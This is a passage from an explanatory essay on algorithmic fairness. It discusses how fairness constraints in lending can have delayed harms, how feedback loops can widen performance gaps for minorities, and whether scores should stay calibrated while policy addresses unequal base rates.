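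Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt studied feedback in lending with Sarah Dean and Esther Rolf in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018). In their model, a loan raises a borrower's credit score if the borrower repays and lowers it if the borrower defaults. Suppose repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150. For someone who repays with probability q, the expected change is

75q − 150(1 − q) = 225q − 150,

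which is positive only if q is above two thirds. A lender that approves everyone above 6/7 makes only loans that raise scores on average, but turns away people between two thirds and 6/7 who would also gain. Lending to more of them would help a group with many such members. But a rule that equalises approval rates could push the lender below two thirds, where loans lower the group's average score. The researchers show that fairness constraints can harm the group they are meant to protect in this way.

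Feedback can also undermine sufficiency. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) models a service that works less well for a minority. Some minority users leave, so the next model has less data about them and may serve them worse. Training on average loss can therefore widen a small initial gap.

### Changing base rates instead of scores

Defenders of calibration can agree that many differences in base rates are unjust. They argue that governments should change the base rates and that scores should reflect them accurately. Barocas and colleagues observe that the narrow and broad views of equality of opportunity are compatible. If people of equal ability had equal opportunities from childhood, they would be similarly qualified by the time an employer or college compared them, and treating similar people alike would no longer pass on an earlier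 injustice.

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, likewise distinguishes whether a procedure is fair from whether society distributes goods justly. On this view, a procedure can be fair even if its results reflect an unjust distribution.

The case for truthful scores is clearest in medicine. Grazioso and colleagues point out that if an illness is more common in one sex, clinicians do not want a model to predict it equally often in men and women. Suppose pollution makes asthma more common in one neighbourhood. Lowering residents' scores would hide their need for treatment without reducing the pollution. With calibrated scores, doctors can treat them now, and public officials can later see whether cleaner air reduces the difference in asthma rates between neighbourhoods.

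This answer assumes that the recorded outcome is the one that matters, which is often false when that outcome is an arrest or a medical cost. It also depends on governments changing the base rates. Barocas and colleagues note that the broad view requires a lot of redistribution, which supporters of the narrow view may strongly oppose. Someone who opposes redistribution can't also defend a lender's decisions by promising that policy will correct the inequality elsewhere.

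Courts, banks and colleges help determine who later has a job, a credit history or a degree, so their own decisions could change base rates. They can take responsibility for these effects without distorting the scores. The university in Kasy's example could keep a calibrated prediction of each applicant's grades and still apply a lower cutoff to applicants who had fewer opportunities. It could then use the predictions to help decide whom to invite to extra classes before the first term. If it raised those applicants' scores instead, it would lose that information.
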